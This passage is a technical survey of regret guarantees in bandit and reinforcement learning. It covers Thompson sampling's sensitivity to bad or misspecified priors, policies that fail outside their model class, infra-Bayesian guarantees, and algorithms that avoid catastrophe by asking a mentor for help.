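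*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) warns that the argument is non-constructive, so it doesn't identify the algorithm. Even a policy that is optimal for the worst prior may not minimise worst-case regret. In the two-environment example, the worst prior is 50/50, and always starting with $a$ is optimal for it, with a Bayesian regret of 500,000. But that policy has a regret of a million in the second environment, whereas choosing the first action by coin toss limits expected regret to 500,000 in both. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) finds conditions under which a policy that is optimal for the worst-case belief also minimises worst-case regret. Its method chooses that belief, so it doesn't depend on a designer's prior.

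Thompson sampling also has bounds that hold in each environment separately, but only for particular priors. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the standard bounds assume a diffuse prior, which makes the agent try every action often enough.

### What a bad prior costs

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) bounds regret in the true environment in terms of $p$, the prior weight on that environment. Liu and Li study two actions and two candidate models, one of which is true, and assume that a single reward can't favour one model over the other by more than a fixed factor. Up to constants, regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T/p}$ when the prior is poor and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when it is good.

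Suppose the prior favours one model by 999 to 1. Over a million rounds, the regret bound is about 32 if the favoured model is true and 31,623 if the other one is. Weighted by the prior, each case contributes about 32, which gives a Bayesian bound of about 63. That bound therefore allows regret about 500 times as large as itself in the less likely environment.

The basic conversion is much weaker at $p = 0.001$. It gives 3.16 million for ten actions and 1.41 million for Liu and Li's two actions, and even the smaller figure is more than the agent can lose. Most of this slack comes from the Bayesian bound rather than the division. A sharper bound accounts for how much uncertainty the prior leaves about which action is best. Odds of 999 to 1 leave little, so the Bayesian bound falls from 1,414 to about 126. Dividing that by 0.001 gives 126,000, which is within a factor of four of Liu and Li's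 result.

They also prove matching lower bounds, so regret can grow at these rates. In their example for a poor prior, the second action succeeds half the time under both models. With $p = 0.001$ and a million rounds, the first action succeeds 51.1% of the time under the true model and 48.9% under the other. Thompson sampling starts by playing the first action only about once in 1,000 rounds, and it learns nothing from the second. The theorem guarantees a regret of at least 133 here, but the agent could lose up to about 11,200, so the lower bound confirms the growth rate but leaves the size of the loss uncertain by a large factor.

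These results rely on a property of Bayes' rule. If $p_t$ is the current weight of the true model, the expected value of $1/p_t$ stays the same from round to round. Suppose an action succeeds 75% of the time under the true model and 25% under its rival, and the true model has a tiny weight. A success divides $1/p_t$ by about three and a failure multiplies it by about three, so on average it stays the same: $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot 3=1$. The agent usually moves towards the truth, but a few early failures can make it much slower to try the action again.

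An agent can use a prior without depending on it so heavily. EXP4, an algorithm for adversarial bandits, can treat each model as an adviser and use the prior as the advisers' starting weights. Liu and Li quote its regret bound as $KT\gamma + \log(1/p)/\gamma$, up to constants, where $\gamma$ is now a tuning parameter. When they tune $\gamma$ so that EXP4 does as well as Thompson sampling with a good prior, EXP4 becomes about as sensitive to a bad prior as Thompson sampling is. Setting $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{T}$ instead gives a bound of about 2,000 when $p = 0.999$, 8,900 when $p = 0.001$, and only about 30,000 when $p$ is one in a trillion. With this setting, however, a good prior no longer brings the bound down to 32.

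Liu and Li's lower bounds extend to any countable set of models, but their upper bounds cover only sets of two models. They conjecture that similar upper bounds hold more generally. Their results also assume no structure that would let the agent learn about one action from another.

### When the prior is only slightly wrong

A designer may worry more about a prior that is slightly wrong everywhere than about one unlikely environment. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that even such a slight error can be serious. In the paper's setting, rewards depend linearly on $d$ unknown numbers, and Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ if it assumes the correct prior and noise.

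In the counterexample, the agent first tests each unknown number once. The numbers then come in pairs, and the agent retests the one in each pair that looks better. If the assumed variance is wrong, this choice leaves a small bias in the estimates. From then on, the agent chooses between an option with zero reward and an action that combines all the numbers, which adds up the small biases. With some fixed probability, the combined action is much better but the agent is confident that it is worse. The zero-reward option reveals nothing, so the mistake can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $d$.

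This can happen even when the observations are more accurate than the algorithm assumes. Drawing from a wider distribution solves the problem but raises the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 10 when $d = 100$. Hamidi and Bayati note that the corresponding upper-confidence-bound method doesn't have this weakness.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, reach a more reassuring conclusion, that performance "degrades gracefully". They compare Thompson sampling that uses the true prior $P$ with Thompson sampling that uses another prior $P'$, in environments drawn from $P$. Over $H$ rounds, total expected reward differs by at most

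$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P') \cdot B .$$

$B$ is the largest possible gap between two actions' average rewards. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for the same set of environments.

One factor of $H$ appears because the two versions may choose differently in any of the $H$ rounds. In each round, the chance that they do is at most twice the distance between the priors. The other factor appears because a single different choice can change everything that follows and so reduce the total reward by up to $BH$.

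With $H = 1{,}000$ and $B = 1$, the bound is two million times the distance, so it is informative only if the distance is below 0.05%. To guarantee a change of at most ten, or 1% of the possible reward, the distance must be at most 0.0005%. This means the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of environments can differ by at most five in a million.

Few designers could know a prior that precisely. Simchowitz and colleagues study how to estimate a prior from earlier tasks. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a standard family of priors, the number of tasks their method needs grows like $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted distance. For ten actions and the distance above, that is about four trillion tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

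A better proof couldn't relax the requirement by much in general, because the paper constructs priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. But the construction needs far more actions than rounds, so a looser requirement may be enough for ordinary problems.

The two papers are compatible because small errors in many parameters can add up to a large distance between two priors. If a prior assumes 1,000 independent normal parameters with variance 1, and the true variance of each is 1.2, the total variation distance is over 0.9. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also assumes that only the prior is wrong, while Hamidi and Bayati's examples include errors about the noise.

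### Experiments with short tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior on tasks of 10 or 20 rounds. They had in mind problems like recommending news to a new visitor, who may leave after a few articles. The agent would eventually overcome a bad prior, but that helps little over so few rounds.

The first experiment had six actions in two groups of three, with closely related average rewards within each group. One agent used the true prior, and another used a wrong prior that treated the actions as independent and equally promising. Two more agents estimated the prior from earlier tasks, and both soon did better than the agent with the wrong prior. The one that also learned how the actions were related came close to the agent with the true prior after 5,000 tasks, while the one that learned only the average rewards levelled off well below it. Learning the prior also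 helped in a similar experiment where rewards depended on features of each action.

In the third experiment, each task was one of sixteen, and the true prior put 90% of its weight on four of them. The wrong prior treated all sixteen as equally likely. Some actions would have revealed which task the agent was in, but they never gave the highest reward. Thompson sampling didn't use them even with the true prior, because it plays only actions that might be the best. An algorithm that looked one step ahead did use them, and with the true prior it earned much more than every version of Thompson sampling. An algorithm can therefore have the correct prior and still use it poorly.

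The distance between the priors in this experiment is 65%, but over ten rounds the theorem is informative only when that distance is below 5%. The experiments show that a better prior helps in practice, but they don't test the guarantee.

### Newer bounds that grow more slowly

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, replace total variation with Kullback–Leibler divergence. They assume that the actions' outcomes are independent of each other and that only the prior is wrong. If $D$ is the divergence of the assumed prior from the true one for each action, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret per round under the true prior is at most

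$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}D}.$$

The second term is the penalty for the wrong prior. It doesn't depend on $T$, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the horizon, not its square. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, keeping the total penalty to ten requires $D$ to be at most 0.00002. Priors that meet this condition can still differ by up to about 0.3% in total variation for each action, several hundred times the distance permitted above. But a limit on the divergence is stricter in another way, because the divergence can be very large when the assumed prior almost rules out something likely.

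Cai and colleagues apply this to models trained to predict the next outcome in a sequence, which can replace an explicit prior. The penalty then depends on how much worse the model's predictions are than those of the best possible predictor. In one experiment, a model used headlines to predict how often people would click on news articles, and its predictions guided which articles to try.

The penalty per round need not shrink as the run gets longer. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a safe lever pays out half the time, and a risky lever pays out either 75% or 25% of the time, with both cases equally likely in reality. The agent's prior, however, gives the 75% case a probability of only $1/T^2$, which is one in a trillion for a run of a million rounds. Thompson sampling then has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ever pulling the risky lever. If the risky lever is the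 better one, the agent misses out on about 250,000 payouts. Yet its Bayesian regret under its own prior is less than a millionth of one payout.

This doesn't contradict the limit theorem, because the prior in the example changes with the horizon. With a fixed weight of one in a trillion, the agent would eventually learn the truth, but it would wait about a trillion rounds on average before first pulling the risky lever. Cai and colleagues explain that classical guarantees fix the environment and let the horizon grow, while worst-case results let the environment get harder as the horizon grows. The example shows that the losses can persist, but not that the formula is accurate, because the formula's penalty here exceeds the most the agent can lose.

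Designers can also change the algorithm. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that standard Thompson sampling has higher regret than necessary in the worst environment, and corrects this by giving extra weight to promising hypotheses. This makes the agent more likely to test an action that is unlikely to be the best under its prior.

Moderate errors in a broad prior may do little harm. In the experiments in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), normal priors with different means and variances produced nearly the same regret. But a normal prior doesn't completely rule out any parameter value, and the experiments tried only what the paper calls reasonable variations, so they don't cover a prior that gives the truth a weight of one in a trillion.

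## Check what is promised when the true environment is outside the model class

Dividing a Bayesian regret bound by the true environment's prior weight works only if that weight is above zero. If it is zero, the environment is outside the model class and the theorem does not apply to it. Worst-case theorems have the same limit, because their worst case is only the worst environment in the class. Even the bounds for adversarial bandits assume that actions do not affect later rounds.

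An environment can be just outside the class, as in Fan and Glynn's bandits whose rewards were slightly noisier than the algorithm assumed. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi constructs policies to show that an algorithm can do well throughout a broad class without doing reasonably well outside it.

### A policy with a planted flaw

An agent has two actions. X always gives a reward of 1 and Y always gives 0, and the agent knows this from the start. In every round it also sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its reward. The model class contains all bandits, so the chance of seeing a 0 may depend on the current action but not on earlier rounds. The agent should always play X. Matolcsi's policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and after the first deviation it plays X forever.

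In a bandit that shows 0 and 1 equally often, the pattern continues each round with probability 1/2, so the policy plays Y $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ times on average. This average is at most about 2.2 for any bandit, so the policy's expected regret stays below 2.2 however long it runs. But if the observations always alternate, the policy plays Y in every round and has a regret of a million after a million rounds.

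Adding a little noise to the alternating observations doesn't fix the problem. Another version of the policy plays Y as long as, after $n$ rounds, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most $\sqrt n$ and at most $\sqrt n$ observations repeat the previous one. Over a million rounds this allows up to 1,000 repeats, but such long sequences are still extremely unlikely in any bandit.

Broadening the class to partially observable MDPs, where the agent's observations depend on a hidden state, removes this particular flaw. Two hidden states are enough to produce an alternating sequence, so a policy with low regret in all such environments must handle it. Matolcsi then uses a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. It begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. No environment with finitely many hidden states is likely to produce this sequence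 for long, so a policy can go wrong on it and still have low regret throughout the class.

Matolcsi (2023) turns this into a prediction task in *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*. The flawed policy guesses every bit of the square-free sequence wrong, even after millions of rounds in which every fourth bit was 0. Always guessing 1 would be right about 61% of the time.

If only a random-looking string triggered the flaw, it would matter little, because the real environment would almost never produce that string either. But a simple rule generates the square-free sequence, so a real environment could produce it reliably, even though every model in the class assigns it an extremely low probability.

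### False promises

Planted flaws slightly reduce reward even inside the class, so in simple cases the best policy for a given prior avoids them. Suppose that the agent's actions don't affect what it observes in any environment in the class, and that at least one of these environments gives every finite sequence nonzero probability. Replacing Y with X then raises expected reward in any situation, so the Bayes-optimal policy never plays Y.

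This argument fails once the class includes environments where actions influence observations. In another of Matolcsi's examples, X still gives more reward than Y, but one of the two observations now brings extra reward. The agent can't actually influence the observations, but they spell out a promise in Morse code of a long run of good observations if the agent plays Y until a certain round. The agent complies and gets nothing. The observations then spell out an apology for the lie and a new promise of reward for playing Y until a later round.

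A Bayes-optimal agent can fall for this repeatedly if its prior gives reasonable weight to honest messages and almost none to other Morse code. Each broken promise rules out one hypothesis, but the prior contains others that promise the reward at later dates. The agent gives up only when the next promised reward is so distant that, after discounting, it isn't worth the wait. For some priors, the agent has played Y for most of its life by then. The class is learnable and none of its hypotheses contains a trap, but the guarantee fails because an environment with repeated false promises isn't in the class.

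The example needs a peculiar prior, and a more natural one may do better. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to sequences with shorter computer programs. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that if every second bit of a sequence is the same, this method learns to predict those bits even when the others follow a pattern that no program can compute. Matolcsi lists as an open question whether this holds when the regular bits are only probably the same, and is unsure whether an agent that also has to act would resist promises of large rewards.

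### What the constructions prove

Matolcsi finds the alternating example somewhat contrived and sees no clear reason why an agent would have that flaw. Matolcsi thinks real failures probably won't look like a policy that behaves sensibly almost everywhere and goes wrong on one sequence. That seems right, since an ordinary bandit algorithm has no rule for alternating observations unless someone adds one.

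The constructions prove that low regret throughout a class does not imply acceptable behaviour outside it. A developer who wants assurance about other environments needs more than a regret guarantee, such as knowledge of how training selects policies. The constructions don't show how often trained systems fail, which depends on the training, the class and the environment.

Still, an ordinary learner can do badly outside its class without any planted flaw. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that predicts coin flips. It assumes the coin has a fixed bias and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it estimates the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If heads and tails alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation.

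Now suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run is entirely the other side. If the agent always bets on the side it considers more likely, it loses every bet in the first third of each run. The run that ends near the millionth flip is 524,288 flips long, so it begins with about 175,000 wrong bets in a row.

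### Why the real world is hardly ever in the class

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that an exact description of the physical world as an MDP would need an astronomical number of states. The world also performs far more computation than any agent inside it.

The agent is part of the true environment. If it had a complete model of that environment, including itself, it could look up its own next action and take a different one, which would contradict the model.

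The true environment can also fall outside the model class when it includes other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game in which each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's model class doesn't include the opponent he faces. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that contains its own learning strategies, and it remains open despite some progress.

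A commenter on Gelb's post objected that an agent may not need to simulate the truth to learn it. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points, either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the agent can find out which rule is true by submitting 100 points that are all connected to each other, because the answer will be 100 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

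The reply was that such cases are rare. A useful class must be one that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn, and such a class is extremely unlikely to also contain an exact description of the universe. This argument is convincing for an agent in the open world, but it doesn't apply to an agent that only plays a board game against a known program.

One older way to weaken the realizability assumption is to add an error term to the regret bound for the distance between the true environment and the model class. This term grows linearly with the horizon, so an error of 0.01 per round adds 10,000 over a million rounds. Appel and Kosoy object that such results typically need the model to be accurate everywhere, whereas realistic approximations are often inaccurate in some regions.

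Another approach is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy in a fixed class. The adversarial bandit bounds are of this type. Kosoy and Pathak note that this works when the class contains few policies but is usually impossible in reinforcement learning without enormous amounts of data.

### Sets of probability distributions

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presented infra-Bayesianism as a new answer to the problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment, using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a hypothesis might be "this lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7". The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set, and it values an action by the worst expected reward the set allows.

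Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It picks one and offers Bob a bet that wins him $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses him $1 otherwise. Bob, a Bayesian, calculates a 50% chance of being right and an expected gain of 5 cents, so he accepts. But Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the true ones, and it picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would answer both questions correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

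Bob could avoid this by adopting the odd belief that his answer affects the truth. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of distributions that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any bet loses money on average under the worst of these distributions, so she refuses to bet and keeps her money.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that chooses an action in each of $T$ rounds, makes an observation and calculates its reward from the two. A model $M$ gives a set of distributions $M(a)$ for each action $a$. The best value the agent could guarantee itself per round, if it knew $M$, is

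$$V_M=\max_a\ \min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

The comparator earns $T\,V_M$. Regret is this amount minus the agent's expected total in the worst environment consistent with $M$. In that environment, the distribution taken from the sets may change every round and may depend on everything the agent has done.

If one lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the guaranteed value is 0.4. An agent that collects 400,000 in a million rounds therefore has no regret, even if the first lever would have paid 700,000. The guaranteed value is a weaker comparator than the best action in the true environment, but the model class only needs to contain a true partial description of that environment. A description that allows every distribution is always true but guarantees nothing, and if several descriptions are true, the guarantee holds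 for the one with the highest value.

Their main theorem bounds regret by the sum of two terms. The first is the reward the agent must forgo to tell apart models that look alike, and the second comes from errors in its forecasts. If the forgone reward shrinks fast enough as the forecasts improve, and total forecast error grows slowly enough, regret grows like $T$ raised to a power below 1. If the forgone reward shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this.

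The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market in which each model bets against the market's odds. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth of all bettors stays the same whatever happens. A true model would profit steadily from inaccurate odds, and since no bettor can win more than the total wealth, the odds can't stay inaccurate for long. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without it, the market could keep forecasting a reward of 0.9 for a lever that gives 0.8 if the true model specifies only that the reward is at least 0.7.

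Appel and Kosoy suggest three applications:

- A household robot could learn fixed probabilities for how objects move but only sets of probabilities for how people behave, since people may react to what the robot did earlier.
- A self-driving car could do the same with physical laws and individual drivers.
- A system that manages investments could allow for traders who study its past behaviour in order to exploit it.

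For MDPs with resets and sets of transition probabilities, the regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. If $H$, $S$ and $A$ are all 10 and the most that can be lost per episode is about 1, the bound is uninformative for the first million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, and in the same example the new bound is lower only after about 100 million episodes.

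The algorithm behind this bound is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak have since found an efficient one, with regret of order $\sqrt T$, for a special case in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and every constraint is linear. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The more general setting of Appel and Kosoy still has no efficient algorithm.

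### The square-free numbers again

An infra-Bayesian class can contain the model "every fourth bit is 0, and the others can be anything". The square-free sequence fits this model, although no finite-state machine generates the whole sequence. Matolcsi shows that an agent with low regret for this model must guess at least about a quarter of the bits in the square-free sequence correctly. If it did worse, an adversary bound only by the model could produce that sequence and cause high regret. Adding "every ninth bit is 0" raises the guarantee to a third.

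The agent doesn't have to guess the fourth bits correctly. One that always guesses 1 gets every fourth bit wrong but is right 61% of the time, so it satisfies the guarantee. Matolcsi would have preferred a theorem about the fourth bits, while Kosoy considers overall success more important than individual guesses. If wrong guesses on the fourth bits caused accidents and the reward function counted all mistakes equally, the guarantee would not prevent any accidents.

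### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems without states (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when each of its sets contains a single distribution.

They then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on the two levers with payout ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change the payout probabilities within these ranges every round. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees 0.4. The Bayesian agents started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these priors favour the first lever. But the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever. The infra-Bayesian agent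 can lose up to 0.3 per round compared with the better lever in that round, while an agent that always pulls the first lever can lose up to 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is still linear, because it never switches, even if the first lever keeps paying more.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds 1 dollar and a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below this threshold. The agent knew all the rules in advance, so the test covered its decisions but not its ability to learn.

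The experiment most relevant to safety had one lever that gave a reward 70% of the time and another that gave one 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the 70% lever also had a small chance of causing a catastrophe that subtracted 1,000 from the total reward. The reported regrets are for runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead prepared for the worse case. The Bayesian agents either chose the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling.

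| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
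| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, but far better than one that was almost certain the world was safe. The latter had little way to discover the danger except through a catastrophe, so it usually kept pulling the better lever until one happened.

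In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent was so cautious that it pulled the worse lever in nearly every round and earned about 30 per run instead of the possible 70. It also wasn't completely safe in risky worlds, because it first had to find out which lever was better. Each pull of the dangerous lever adds 9.6 to the regret, so the regret totals imply that the median run contained one such pull and the worst 5% of runs each contained at least 15.

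These results are evidence about a badly wrong prior over a model class that includes the true environment. The Bayesian agents considered the risky worlds possible but gave them a weight of only 1%. The experiment doesn't show how an infra-Bayesian agent behaves when none of its models is true. The dangerous lever, which Aryal and colleagues call a trap, isn't one in the sense used here, because the agent can still earn as much per round after a catastrophe as before.

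### What infra-Bayesian guarantees leave out

An infra-Bayesian theorem still has a model class, and its guarantee is only as strong as the most informative true model in that class allows. Matolcsi suspects that the models would have to describe the world in great detail to be useful and calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak".

Unexplained good luck also weakens regret guarantees. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and none of its models explains either event. It is now doing better than its guaranteed value, so it could touch the stove again without exceeding the regret bound. A commenter objected that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, which every learner has to do. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and found it weird that the weather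 could cancel the guarantee. The commenter then conceded that the bound doesn't rule out touching the stove again, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only to test a plausible hypothesis that it is sometimes good.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps either. An ordinary environment is an infra-Bayesian model whose sets each contain a single distribution. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore also fail on Kosoy's two environments, where one action is safe and the other leads to ruin.

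A designer could instead put both environments into one set and treat the choice between them as unknowable. With the cautious third action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, the best guaranteed value is 0.5 per round. The cautious agent then has zero regret, but so does an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the other two actions and ends in ruin half the time. This is because the worst case is taken only over environments, and the value within each environment is still averaged over the coin toss.

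## Guarantees that do limit the chance of catastrophe, and what they assume

In all the theorems so far, the agent's score is a sum of rewards, so enough good rounds can make up for a terrible one. A guarantee against catastrophe needs a different score or a restriction on what the agent may do. It also needs a source of knowledge about danger, because Kosoy's two environments show that an agent can't safely learn which action is fatal by trial and error. In most of the theorems below, a mentor provides that knowledge.

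### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the agent's chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is then the product of the payoffs, even if the risks in different rounds depend on each other. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

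$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the payoff, $x_t$ the situation in round $t$, $y_t$ the agent's action and $\pi^m(x_t)$ the action the mentor would take. If the agent asks for help, it learns the mentor's action and takes it.

Sublinear regret in the sum of payoffs is far too weak to keep this product high. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is $1/\sqrt t$ in every round from the second on. The average chance over a million rounds is about 0.2%, and it keeps falling with more rounds. The sum of payoffs is about 2,000 below the maximum, a smaller shortfall than the 3,162 in the running example. But the agent's chance of surviving the first 100 rounds is about one in 770 million, and its chance of surviving all million is below $10^{-800}$. By contrast, if the risk is $10^{-9}$ in every round, the total chance of catastrophe over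 a million rounds is about 0.1%.

If the risk of catastrophe is $1/T$ in each of $T$ rounds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% for any large $T$. For that chance to go to zero, the average risk per round must fall faster than $1/T$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as $T$ grows.

This is possible, even though an agent's total risk can only increase as it runs, because the theorem, like Kosoy's reply to Everitt, compares agents built for different horizons. Those built for longer horizons take less risk from the start. An agent built for a million rounds has no guarantee for later rounds.

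The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. This reflects reality, where people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

### Why a mentor is not enough

Asking the mentor for help in every round would save the mentor no work, so Plaut and colleagues also want the number of questions to be sublinear in $T$. They prove that this is incompatible with safety in general, because the worst-case regret of any algorithm that asks so rarely approaches 1 as $T$ grows. This means that the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

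In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. This range consists of many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from the mentor's answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It must then guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries a risk of one in 40,000 on average and at most one in 20,000. About 900,000 rounds fall in the sections where the agent guesses, and over those rounds the small risks reduce its chance of survival to about one in 77,000.

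Knowing all the situations in advance doesn't solve the agent's problem, because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern that would let the agent work out the answer for one section from the answers for others.

### How the agent decides when to ask

The positive theorem assumes such a pattern. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and that an ordinary online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm for two actions works as follows:

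1. Before the first round, the agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
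4. It then searches its record of unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help, and finds the most similar one where the mentor chose the proposed action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.
5. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The similarity check limits how dangerous each difference can be, provided that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. This condition, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, requires a constant $L$ such that if the agent is in situation $x$ and does what the mentor would do in another situation $x'$, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

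Suppose an agent judges X-rays and $L$ is 0.001 per millimetre. Applying the mentor's answer for a 3 mm spot to a 3.1 mm spot then changes the risk by at most 0.0001. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and under a suitable measure the two spots would be very different. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it needs a reliable way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

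Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every action other than the mentor's were certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that no algorithm can do this with few questions, even under the theorem's other assumptions.

Whether a class is learnable depends on its structure and on how situations arise. For example, if the class consists of rules of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some size", an adversary can force mistakes forever by always presenting a size the learner is still unsure about. The same class is easy to learn if the sizes come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on any small range. The theorem covers both cases, but it requires a more restricted class against an adversary.

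Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the total regret is $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The next table shows what this implies when the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

| Dimensions | Chance of catastrophe in a million rounds | Share of rounds with a question | Rounds needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 million |
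| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | $10^{42}$ |

The logarithms multiply the risk by at least 14 at a million rounds, so the real bounds are worse. A description of an X-ray also has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient in the long run, but it doesn't show that any realistic system will.

### High reward in environments with traps

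An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless. *Avoiding Catastrophe* left open whether an agent in an MDP with traps and no resets can achieve sublinear regret while asking a sublinear number of questions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, even with infinitely many states. Regret is again measured against the mentor, who starts in the same state as the agent but then follows a separate path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows in every later round.

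The proof has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. One example has a million rounds, one-dimensional states and $L=1$.

The construction starts with an ordinary learner that sees the correct action after every round and makes at most ten mistakes in total. To ask fewer questions, the new agent asks at random in only about 3% of rounds and learns from those. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by about 32, to 316.

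Suppose the similarity check makes the agent ask for help whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.001 away. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 0.32.

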